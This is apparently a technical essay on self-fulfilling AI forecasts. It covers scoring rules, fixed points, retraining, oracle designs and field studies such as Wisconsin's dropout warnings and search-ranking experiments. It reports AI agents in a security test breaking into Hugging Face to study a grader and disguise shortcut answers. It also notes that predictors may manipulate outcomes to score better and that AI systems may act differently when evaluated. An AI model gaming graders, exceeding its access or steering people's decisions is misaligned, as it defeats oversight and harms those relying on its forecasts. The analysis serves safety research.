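Choosing between finished versions is also a weak way to select anything complicated. Picking the better of two versions can at most double the chance of getting a given trait, and picking the best of sixteen can multiply it by at most sixteen. A slight upward bias is common enough to be selected this way, but a complicated plan that arises by chance in one version in a billion would remain very rare unless many rounds of selection built on one another.

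The company can avoid the problem by comparing versions on erased weeks or on a fixed set of old records. Tags help identify suitable records.

The company still can't ignore consequences altogether. If a version's warnings cause panic, the company should stop sending them. Bengio and colleagues put such decisions in the scaffold, under explicit criteria that people can audit. The company could change the scaffold's rule for releasing warnings and still choose its predictors by how well they fit fixed data. Customers' choices are harder to govern with a rule. If residents abandon the less accurate of two services, they select for predictors that steer outcomes, even if nobody changes the training code.

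### Working out self-fulfilling answers from old data

A predictor trained only on old records might work out that forecasts can fulfil themselves. History books describe bank runs, and a capable model could infer how a forecast might cause one from what it knows about how people react. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that steering could arise through generalisation once developers deploy the model where it knows it can influence outcomes, even if all the training data are historical.

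A predictor trained on old records might learn to report what the evidence implies, or it might learn to announce whatever number will have the smallest error after release. Both rules give the same answer on every record that the answer can't affect, so old records can't be used to tell which one it has learned. In the fuel example, the rules give different answers only after deployment, when the second gives 1.00. Leaving out consultation tags wouldn't solve this, because the model can learn the second rule without seeing examples of its own influence.

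There is some evidence that AI systems act on guesses about how they will be scored. Lu and Bengio describe the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers and believed that an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject their results. They attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked and to make the results look legitimate. The grader actually checked only whether the answers were correct, so the agents were responding to a scoring rule that didn't exist. But the incident is weak evidence about the proposed predictor, because these agents had tasks to complete and, according to Lu and Bengio, current frontier models receive rewards for the effects of their outputs, while the predictor would not.

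One reply to the argument is that the second rule takes more computation. The predictor would have to estimate the effect of every answer it might give and then pick one, which wouldn't improve its score on old records. This reply is less convincing for a predictor trained to answer do(...) queries, because it already does most of that computation. The sceptic's objection to tags is therefore strongest for this kind of predictor.

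The scaffold offers some protection. It can query the predictor for the probability of a shortage if the scaffold released a forecast of 1.00, and the correct answer is 0.80. A scaffold that uses such answers to decide what to release doesn't have to rely on the predictor's reply to the plain question, but it still depends on the predictor answering the more specific questions honestly.

Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that dangerous predictors are rare and that training has no direct reason to find them. They prove that the probability of training producing one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. They expect both to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging dangerous answers to be safe. They acknowledge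 that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The argument also applies better to harms that require many errors. Gradually manipulating thousands of users would take a long series of coordinated errors, but a single public forecast might be enough to start a run on the town's petrol stations.

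## Choosing among answers that would each come true

In the town where publishing a forecast of p adds 0.5p to a 0.30 chance of a shortage, only a forecast of 60% comes true. Shortages are more common than forecast after any lower forecast and less common after any higher one. An announced probability p is a self-consistent answer, or a fixed point of the reaction function g, if g(p) = p.

Some questions have several self-consistent answers, and some have none. In either case, knowing exactly how people will react is not enough for a predictor to determine which number to announce.

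### When a self-consistent answer exists

On a graph of g, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, self-consistent answers lie where the curve meets the diagonal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge. So if people's reactions have no sudden jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal at least once. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, in their 1954 replies to Morgenstern.

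A forecast has exactly one self-consistent answer if changing it always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount. This is true of the town, where raising the forecast by ten points raises the risk by only five. If people react so strongly that the probability changes by more than the forecast over part of the range, the curve can cross the diagonal several times, and each crossing is a self-consistent answer.

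There can be no self-consistent answer if the chance of the outcome jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 1/2. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so any forecast above 1/2 makes the chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

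A less abrupt policy would restore a self-consistent answer. For example, if the chance of distancing equalled the forecast, g(p) would be 1 − p and a forecast of 1/2 would come true. The forecaster can also make a conditional forecast, such as "a certain outbreak without distancing and none with it", which is correct whatever the policymakers do. The paper proves that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when its conditions cover every route from the forecast to the outcome.

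### A start-up with three possible answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too. A high number brings in money and effort, while a low one drives them away. The reaction function is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of these numbers comes true if the oracle announces it. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.40.

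Suppose the developers score the oracle by its squared error after release. The expected error is then (p − g)² + g(1 − g). The first term is the squared difference between the forecast p and the resulting probability g, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows g.

| Announced chance p | Resulting chance g(p) | Squared mismatch | Unpredictability | Expected error |
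|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.008 | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Announcements of 0.10 and 0.90 get the same score, although the start-up probably fails after the first and probably succeeds after the second. An announcement of 0.80 has a larger error only because the outcome is then less certain. Announcing 0 or 1 gives the smallest errors, but neither announcement comes true. For example, an oracle that announces 0 tells the founder that failure is certain when she still has a 5% chance of success.

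### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem for a forecaster who knows g and wants the best score. With squared error, the learning and steering terms described earlier cancel out at the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, so

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − 1/2).

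The left side is the mismatch. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly 1/2 or the slope g′(p) is zero.

In other cases, a forecaster that starts from a self-consistent answer can reduce its error by exaggerating slightly. If it announces 0.91 instead of 0.90, the chance of success rises to 0.908. The gap between the forecast and the chance of success is squared, so it adds only about 0.000005 to the error. But the outcome becomes more predictable, which reduces the error by about 0.006.

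Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. Under these rules, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1.

They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. Let L be the largest absolute slope of the reaction function. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast has a mismatch of at most L/2. If L is less than 1, the forecast is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the only self-consistent answer. In the town, L is 0.5, so these limits are 0.25 and 0.50. The town's best-scoring forecast, 1.00, has a mismatch of 0.20 and is 0.40 from the self-consistent answer, 0.60.

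The logarithmic score, which developers commonly use to train language models, has a tighter limit of about 0.22L. In the town, the forecast that scores best is about 82%, which makes shortages 71% likely. This is closer to the truth than announcing 100%, but it would still exaggerate the risk and cause extra shortages.

With more than two outcomes, the errors in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations were usually well below the theoretical limits. Across 948 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The simulations used a simple model, so they don't measure how large the errors are in real markets.

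Their bank example shows why even a small exaggeration could matter. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. But under their formula with squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely. A forecaster scored this way would announce a run that it could have made unlikely with an accurate forecast of 10%.

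### Changing the score

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no question with a known limit on the slope, they can design a score whose best forecast is as close to the truth as they like.

The drawback is that the penalty for a given mistake varies enormously from one forecast to another. Paying a human expert by such a rule might mean staking millions of dollars on accuracy for forecasts near 2/3 and only a few cents for forecasts near 1/2. An AI trained with it might learn to forecast well only where mistakes are heavily penalized. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with an equally strong guarantee has this flaw. For three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an error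 below a certain limit, which rises the more strongly people react to the forecast.

*Conditional Forecasts* takes another approach, which is to penalise only the mismatch. This removes any reward for making the world more predictable, but it requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose that an oracle announces 0.90 for 20 similar start-ups and 17 of them succeed. The observed rate is 0.85, and the estimated squared mismatch is

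(0.85 − 0.90)² − (0.85 × 0.15)/19 = −0.004.

Subtracting the last term removes the average effect of chance, so a single estimate can be negative even though the true value can't be. On average the estimates are correct, so the forecaster does best by announcing a number that comes true.

For the start-up, this score rules out 0 and 1, but 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 now tie at zero. The system does best by answering honestly, but the score doesn't determine which honest answer the founder receives.

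### Retraining until the forecast stops changing

Developers who never optimise the score after release can still end up at a self-consistent answer. Suppose the oracle rates many start-ups like the founder's, and the developers retrain it each year on the previous year's results. Before the service opened, 40% of these start-ups succeeded, so the first version announces 0.40. The success rate then falls to 31%, so the next version announces 0.31. Later versions announce 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.10.

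If the first version had announced 0.81 instead, the forecasts would have risen to 0.90. The slope at 0.80 is 1.17, so each round of retraining magnifies even a small error and moves the forecasts further from 0.80. The slopes at 0.10 and 0.90 are 0.49 and 0.79, so errors near those answers shrink.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for probability forecasts with a strictly proper score, the self-consistent answers are exactly those that Perdomo and colleagues called performatively stable in 2020, because retraining leaves them unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues consider retraining safer than optimising the score after release, because retraining doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. But it can still do harm without a goal. In this example, it cuts the success rate from 40% to 10%, even though every forecast is accurate at the end.

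Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines retraining when a model's influence is strong. In his basic model, the average outcome is s + βp, where p is the prediction, β is the strength of the feedback, and s is the part that doesn't depend on p, which he calls the stable signal. In the town, s is 0.30 and β is 0.5. Successive versions would announce 0.30, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, halving the distance to 0.60 each time.

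If β is 1 or more, retraining doesn't settle. On a video platform, for example, raising a video's predicted watch time might raise its actual watch time by even more. Hardt's solution is to penalise large predictions during training by adding δ times the squared prediction to the loss. Each new prediction is then (s + βp)/(1 + δ), and retraining settles if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ.

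The penalty stabilises the predictions by making them inaccurate. With δ = 1, the town's service would settle on forecasting a 20% chance of a shortage, but shortages would occur in 40% of weeks. Such predictions can still rank videos by quality if the feedback is equally strong for all of them, but they would mislead residents who want to know the risk of a shortage.

Hardt also shows that developers can recover β from three successive versions. In the town, the forecast rises by 0.15 and then by 0.075, so β is 0.075/0.15 = 0.5. The stable signal s is then 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30, which here is the rate without any forecast. But the calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If a new depot reduces s to 0.25 before the second update, the third forecast will be 0.475, and the same calculation will give β = 0.17 and s = 0.40.

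Even a correctly calculated s may differ from what would happen if nobody consulted the model, because s is the outcome when the model predicts zero, and people may react differently to a forecast of zero than to no forecast. For example, the founder's start-up has a 5% chance of success if the oracle announces 0, but a 40% chance if it gives no answer.

### Choosing by a written rule

A scaffold can search for all the self-consistent answers and choose among them. It queries the predictor for the outcome of announcing each possible number, keeps the numbers that would come true, and applies a rule that its developers wrote in advance. According to Heitzig, Bengio and colleagues suggest criteria for such a rule that include how closely the outcome would match the announced number and how much harm the announcement is predicted to cause.

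If the developers count a failed start-up as harm, the scaffold will announce 0.90. That choice steers the outcome, but by a rule that people chose and can inspect. People may still disagree about the rule, and a regulator worried about investors putting their savings into risky companies might prefer 0.10. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that choosing the answer that is better for people raises much the same alignment problem as letting an AI act directly, and developers had hoped to avoid that problem by building an oracle.

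A test of whether an answer comes true may also leave more candidates than expected. Suppose the scaffold considers whole percentages and accepts a mismatch of up to one percentage point. In the start-up example, it would accept 9%, 10% and 11%, as well as every forecast from 76% to 93%, where g stays close to the diagonal. The rule for choosing among these candidates would then largely determine the answer.

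### Leaving the decision to the user

Another option is to ask for conditional forecasts and let the user choose an action. For example, the founder could ask about her chance of success with each of two products. But if an oracle is scored only on the product she chooses, then, like the expert in the solar and wind example, it may give false forecasts to steer her towards the more predictable one.

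The zero-sum scores from *Joint Scoring Rules*, in which each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's, also remove this incentive. Suppose two forecasters know that the founder's chance of success is 0.50 with product A and 0.25 with product B. A forecaster scored alone would have an expected squared error of 0.25 if she chose A and 0.1875 if she chose B, so it would gain by talking her out of A. Under zero-sum scoring, two honest forecasters each score zero whichever product she chooses.

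The founder also needs a rule for handling disagreement. One rule is to use the more favourable forecast for each product. If one forecaster claims that A has only a 0.20 chance, she still chooses A because the other honestly reports 0.50, and the liar loses 0.09 points on average. If one claims that B has a 0.60 chance, she chooses B, and the liar loses about 0.12 points. The paper proves that in every equilibrium of this game, she chooses the product she would choose if she knew the true probabilities.

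This proof assumes the forecasters know those probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do. The basic version also gives them only a weak reason to be honest about the product the founder rejects. Experiments in a toy environment support the method, but they don't show how it would perform with large AI systems.

For the original start-up question, the oracle could forecast success with and without investment, and the investors would decide. But if the forecast also affects how hard the employees work, conditioning on investment doesn't account for every way the forecast influences the outcome. Each conditional forecast could then have several self-consistent answers.

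### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among those answers. In his proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities according to a fixed mathematical rule.

Requiring only that the announced set contain the resulting probability is too weak. The sets {0.10} and {0.90} both meet that condition, so the oracle would still have a choice, and the useless answer "between 0 and 1" always meets it. Heitzig therefore allows for readers who act on any part of the announced set C, and requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from the possible ways of doing so. Several sets may meet this stricter condition, but by the Knaster–Tarski theorem one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set.

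To find it, a program starts with no answer and repeatedly adds the consequences of what it has found so far. For the start-up, it needs to know how people react to a set as well as to a single number. Heitzig assumes that uncertainty pulls them towards the no-answer chance of 0.40. For a set with midpoint m and width w, the resulting chance is

(1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.40.

Giving no answer leads to 0.40, so the program adds that number. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing the pair {0.31, 0.40} leads to 0.27. Continuing in this way produces every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

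This answer contains 0.10 but neither 0.80 nor 0.90. The search starts at 0.40, which is below the threshold at 0.80, so it never reaches the optimistic answers. Heitzig also offers a variant that treats all the self-consistent numbers alike by including them from the start. It gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90, and announcing that range leads to a 41% chance of success. The range favours none of the three answers, but the founder learns very little from it.

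Scattered points are awkward to report, and the result is often simpler if the oracle may report only an unbroken range. If a higher forecast never lowers the resulting chance, and people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some number inside it, the range runs from the chance when no answer is given to the self-consistent number that retraining would reach from there. For the town, the answer would be "30% to 60%". This would tell residents that the chance of a shortage is 30% without the service and 60% if everyone believes the self-fulfilling forecast.

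The rule removes the oracle's discretion, but the developers must still choose between the smallest set and the even-handed variant, and decide whether to allow scattered points. The predictor must also estimate reactions to many sets that nobody will announce. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because an outcome tests only the answer that the oracle gave.

### Reporting what would happen without an answer

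An oracle can avoid this choice by reporting the figure for the case where it isn't consulted, which is 0.40 for the start-up. This figure is unique once the developers have specified what "no answer" means, and it exists even when no answer would come true if announced.

Heitzig objects that it is false to assume nobody will read the answer, because anyone who asks the oracle a question expects to read it. If the founder and her investors take the answer of 40% at face value, her chance of success falls to 31%.

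One reply is that people often ask for a forecast so that they can change the outcome. In the Covid example, the no-answer forecast is that an outbreak is certain. This is wrong once policymakers have acted on it, but it gives them the reason to act, and no other kind of unconditional forecast would be correct either. The baker who asked about running out of cash is in a similar position.

The objection is also weak when the reader can't affect the outcome much. If releasing or withholding any answer can't change the probability by more than one percentage point, the no-answer forecast and any self-consistent answer differ by at most one point.

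The objection to a forecast that assumes nobody reads it is much stronger for an investor who is deciding whether to fund the start-up after everyone else has read the forecast. She needs to know how likely success is now, and 40% is too high. The oracle could publish both figures, as in "40% if nobody had read this, but 31% now that you have". But people would react to the second figure too, so if it has to remain correct after they read it, the oracle must again look for a self-consistent answer, and there may be several.

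"No answer" can also mean that the oracle doesn't exist. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people in that world might build another oracle and ask it the same question. Developers could specify a world in which nobody can build oracles, but that world may be too unlike ours to be useful. They also can't produce training examples from it, as they can by hiding real answers at random.

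As a compromise, the same article suggests predicting what would happen if a simpler system with fixed answers took the oracle's place. If the simpler system always announced 0.40, the oracle would report 0.31, the only candidate. But releasing 0.31 would lower the chance of success to 0.23, so this forecast wouldn't be accurate after release either.

A no-answer forecast therefore seems best for private planning, for warnings that people can act on, and for questions whose answers have little effect. It is still a useful baseline for a public forecast with a strong effect, but somebody has to decide what else to announce.

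### Does knowing its influence make a predictor choose?

A predictor that models its influence perfectly correctly predicts that announcing 0.10 leads to 0.10 and announcing 0.90 leads to 0.90, but this gives no reason to announce one number rather than the other. In the start-up example, yearly retraining reached 0.10 even though no version of the predictor modelled its influence, so self-fulfilling answers can also arise without such a model.

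If the scaffold queries the predictor about what would happen after a specified announcement, there is one correct answer. Heitzig notes that the design by Bengio and colleagues treats released answers as interventions for this reason, so the problem of choosing among several answers arises in the scaffold and not in the predictor.

Suppose instead that the scaffold asks "Will the start-up succeed?" and releases whatever number it gets back. Three replies would be accurate. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward the predictor for preferring any of them, but it also doesn't determine which one it gives. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained only on old data might settle on a fixed point by repeatedly adjusting its forecast to match what it expects to follow from that forecast, and that the result would depend on where it started. That seems less dangerous than a choice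 made for a purpose, but the founder could still receive a forecast of 0.10 for no good reason.

Modelling influence thus mostly reveals a choice that the scaffold, its developers or the users must make, but the predictor's errors can still affect that choice. Between 0.80 and 0.90, the start-up's reaction function is never more than half a percentage point above the diagonal. If the predictor underestimates the chance of success by half a point throughout, both optimistic answers drop off the scaffold's list, leaving only the one near 0.09. To measure the chance of success after one particular announcement with a standard error of half a point, developers would need the results of about 5,000 similar start-ups.

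## Checking the separation in practice

In the town where forecasts cause hoarding, shortages would occur in 30% of weeks without a forecast, but they occur in 60% of weeks when the predictor announces a 60% chance. Developers who checked only what happened after forecasts were released would find nothing wrong. To learn whether a predictor has separated the effect of its forecasts from what would have happened without them, they need tests that a predictor unable to do this would fail.

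### Accurate models that harm and useful ones that look wrong

Accuracy after release can be badly misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and the hospital then treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

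The table gives invented figures for this example and for a useful model, which prompts doctors to give preventive drugs to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Each example has two equally large groups of patients. AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks people. For the survival model, it is the chance that a random survivor has a higher score than a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

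| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC of the survival model | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Heart attacks, low-risk patients | 10% | 10% |
| Heart attacks, high-risk patients | 30% | 15% |
| AUC of the heart attack model | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the one that causes deaths and withdraw the one that prevents heart attacks. Sperrin and colleagues warned in 2019 that prognostic models can become victims of their own success, and called for explicit causal reasoning to prevent this. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models with a stable or rising AUC even when treatment effects were unremarkable.

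Checking calibration, which means comparing forecast rates with observed ones, can reveal the problem only until the model is retrained. The survival model forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them now survive, so the hospital can see that something has changed. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the forecast drops to 30% and becomes accurate again, but the patients still go without treatment.

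Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference, so good calibration at both times isn't reassuring either. Their proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

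### Forecasting what happens without an answer

Developers can test the separation directly by withholding warnings at random. They freeze the predictor, and each time residents ask about fuel, the scaffold requests two forecasts, one for sending a warning and one for sending nothing. It stores both before randomly selecting whether to withhold the warning. At the end of the week, the developers compare the forecast for the selected option with what the clerk recorded. The training data must not include any of these weeks.

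Suppose residents ask in 1,000 weeks and the scaffold withholds 100 warnings. The table compares three predictors' average forecasts with the recorded rates.

| | Warning withheld | Warning sent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded shortage rate | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Correct predictor | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Predictor that ignores the warning | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictor that relies on the "consulted" tag | 0.18 | 0.62 |

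The last predictor has learned the shortage rate in untagged weeks, which is low mainly because of confounding. In the 900 weeks with a warning, it does exactly as well as the correct predictor, and the one that ignores warnings is off by only 0.02. In the withheld weeks, the last predictor is off by 0.24 and the one that ignores warnings by 0.18. With a standard error of 0.05, neither of these errors is likely to be due to chance.

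A predictor can fail this check even if it hasn't confused its influence with other causes. It may have too little information about fuel supplies, in which case its forecasts will probably be poor in warned weeks too. Or residents may have heard the withheld warnings from the next town. Developers should also check trouble weeks and quiet weeks separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

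A predictor can pass this test and still be wrong about when warnings have an effect. If warnings add 0.25 in trouble weeks and nothing in quiet weeks, and trouble occurs in 80% of the weeks when residents ask, the average effect is 0.20. A predictor that adds 0.20 every week gets that average right.

Changing the release policy would expose the mistake. If the scaffold starts sending warnings only in trouble weeks, this predictor will forecast a shortage rate of 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.58, but the clerk will record 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.62. This gap would reach twice its standard error after about 600 weeks with a question. The developers must store the forecast before they change the policy, and keep the old policy in some randomly chosen towns in case a new depot opens at the same time.

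### Tests that need no new outcomes

Other tests give results immediately. One checks whether setting an answer changes the probabilities the predictor gives to earlier events. Developers ask for the probability that Monday's tanker was late, first with the answer set to "no prediction", then to 20%, then to 90%. The probability should stay the same. The questions should include events that happened after the training data end but before the answer, since the rule in Remark 3.29 of the Scientist AI paper doesn't protect those.

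The test also needs a control, in which the developers tell the predictor that residents asked for and received a warning. The probability of supply trouble should then rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A predictor whose forecast rises in both versions is treating a deliberately set answer as evidence about the tanker. If the forecast never changes, the predictor may not be using the log. Because small changes of wording can shift a neural network's output, developers should measure how much the forecast varies when they rephrase the question.

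Answers that arrive too late to affect the outcome provide another check. Suppose shortages occur in 40 of 100 weeks, always by Thursday, and residents can ask about that week's fuel only on Friday. They ask in 36 of the weeks with a shortage and in 18 of the others. The shortage rate is then 36 / 54 = 67% in weeks with an answer and 4 / 46 = 9% in the rest, although no answer affected a shortage. If a predictor estimates that releasing Friday's answer changes the chance of Thursday's shortage, it is treating a reaction to the outcome as a cause. A Scientist AI's causal models must respect timestamps, so failing this check would suggest that the log contains wrong dates.

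A predictor that assumes its answers never affect anything can easily pass both checks. Developers therefore also need cases where they know the true effect, which they can get by building small artificial worlds, as in the 2022 census experiments. They write the equations, generate a log, train a predictor on it and compare its estimates with the effects they put in. Some of these effects should be zero or negative. If the estimates are wrong even though the log contains enough information to get them right, the training method is at fault.

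Some of the worlds should produce logs that don't contain enough information to determine the effect of warnings. The town and the hypothetical island have identical logs, but warnings add 0.20 in one and nothing in the other. The logs don't justify a confident prediction of 0.20 for both. If these two worlds are the only possibilities and start out equally likely, the predictor should report an average effect of 0.10 and give each world a probability of one half.

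This matters for a Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as one that approximates the Bayesian posterior. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient. An estimate of 0.10 in the town would be honest in this sense but still wrong. A test on withheld answers would detect the error but couldn't show whether the predictor had approximated the posterior badly or the data were uninformative. Developers can distinguish these two causes in a small artificial world, where they can calculate the exact posterior.

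Developers have to keep some artificial worlds out of training to use as tests, preferably ones with different kinds of reaction. A capable model may also recognise that a world is artificial. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This is less of a problem with random withholding, because the predictor gives its forecasts before anyone knows which weeks will count.

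### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The most extensive field study of predictions and later outcomes is *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). It examined the forecasts that Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System made for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk.

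The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But it consistently underestimated their chances. For example, about 80% of White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated.

Successful help for the flagged students would produce errors in this direction. To find out whether that had happened, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design at the cut-off between labels. Students with an adjusted score just below 0.785 got a high-risk label, and those just above it a moderate-risk one. The two groups had similar attendance and backgrounds.

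| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

The labels may have helped, but the results are also consistent with no effect. Even the upper limit of 11.6 points is much too small to explain the 45-point gap between forecast and outcome, so most of that gap probably reflects ordinary model error. Reliably detecting a true effect of 4.8 points would require roughly four times as many students near the cut-off, and the study already used most of a decade of statewide data.

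The researchers also checked whether the old predictions carried information about graduation beyond the student data behind them. Giving those predictions to a new model raised its AUC from 0.862 to 0.863. This small difference is consistent with the predictions having no influence, but Perdomo and colleagues caution that the predictions may not have varied enough for the test to work. Each year's model gave a fixed output for a given student, so predictions for similar students varied only because the state retrained the model every year.

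The state had limited records of whether schools consulted the system. Login data from 2018 to 2021 show that about two thirds of school districts opened it at least once a year, and the researchers limited their analysis of the labels to those districts. A login doesn't show which students' scores anyone read, since staff could download a whole district's scores in one visit. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. So if the labels had no effect, the records can't show whether schools ignored them or gave extra help that didn't work.

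The state was training on outcomes that earlier scores could have influenced. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores exist from 2013–14 onwards, so at least three of the five year groups had received them.

### Search rankings

Researchers get much clearer results when they can randomise what people see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the order of search results affects clicks. They had no access to Google's or Bing's software, so they wrote a browser extension that could rearrange the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page unchanged or altered it, for example by swapping the top two results.

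Eighty-five volunteers used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024, and 45,625 of their clicks were usable. On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it appeared second. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, the combination of advertisements, shopping boxes and a drop of one place reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, though such pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

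Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned only from clicks on its own pages, those clicks would therefore appear to confirm its ranking, even if it had put the second-best result first. Google's order seemed to reflect relevance to some extent, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in that position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

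The researchers took several precautions that would also suit a forecasting service. If a volunteer repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement, so nobody saw two versions. The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, when knowing about the study might have changed how people behaved. They also kept the changes small, because the comparison would have been invalid if one search had affected the next. The European Commission had to stop an earlier experiment on Bing after a week because it made the search results noticeably worse.

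The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in British data. A more important limit is that the experiment measures clicks, which follow within moments. An outside researcher could use a similar extension to hide some of a chatbot's forecasts, but would still have to find out what happened afterwards.

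### Hospital models that affect one another

Hospitals retrain models on patients whose care may have changed because of earlier alerts. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the consequences in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). The simulations used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the models predicted death and acute kidney injury (Belli, 2023, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*).

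The study covers three situations: a hospital retrains a model after using it, builds a new model while another is in use, or runs two models at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the findings as showing that models may impair their own performance and that of other models.

A consultation tag for one model can miss the influence of another. Suppose a kidney model's alert leads a doctor to give fluids, and the patient survives. To anyone using the record to train a model that predicts death, the patient's early symptoms will now look less deadly. A tag showing whether the doctor consulted the death model wouldn't reveal the kidney model's influence. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track every individual affected by machine learning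 predictions, which would amount to a consultation log shared by all of a hospital's models.

Because the researchers simulated how care changed, the study shows that this deterioration can happen but not how common it is. Real cases are harder to interpret. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the same difficulty in replacing a risk score in Scotland, where family doctors can already see the old version and may act on it. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study, followed four deployed medical AI systems for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. Model updates therefore cannot explain any drift, but many things in a hospital can change besides doctors' reactions to the predictions.

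### Questions that people ask only once

Wisconsin asked the same question about roughly 65,000 students in each grade every year. Users of a general question-answering system might ask whether a particular start-up will succeed, a treaty will hold or a drug will work, and those questions may never come up again. Developers can still withhold some answers at random, but they have to pool different kinds of questions to measure anything.

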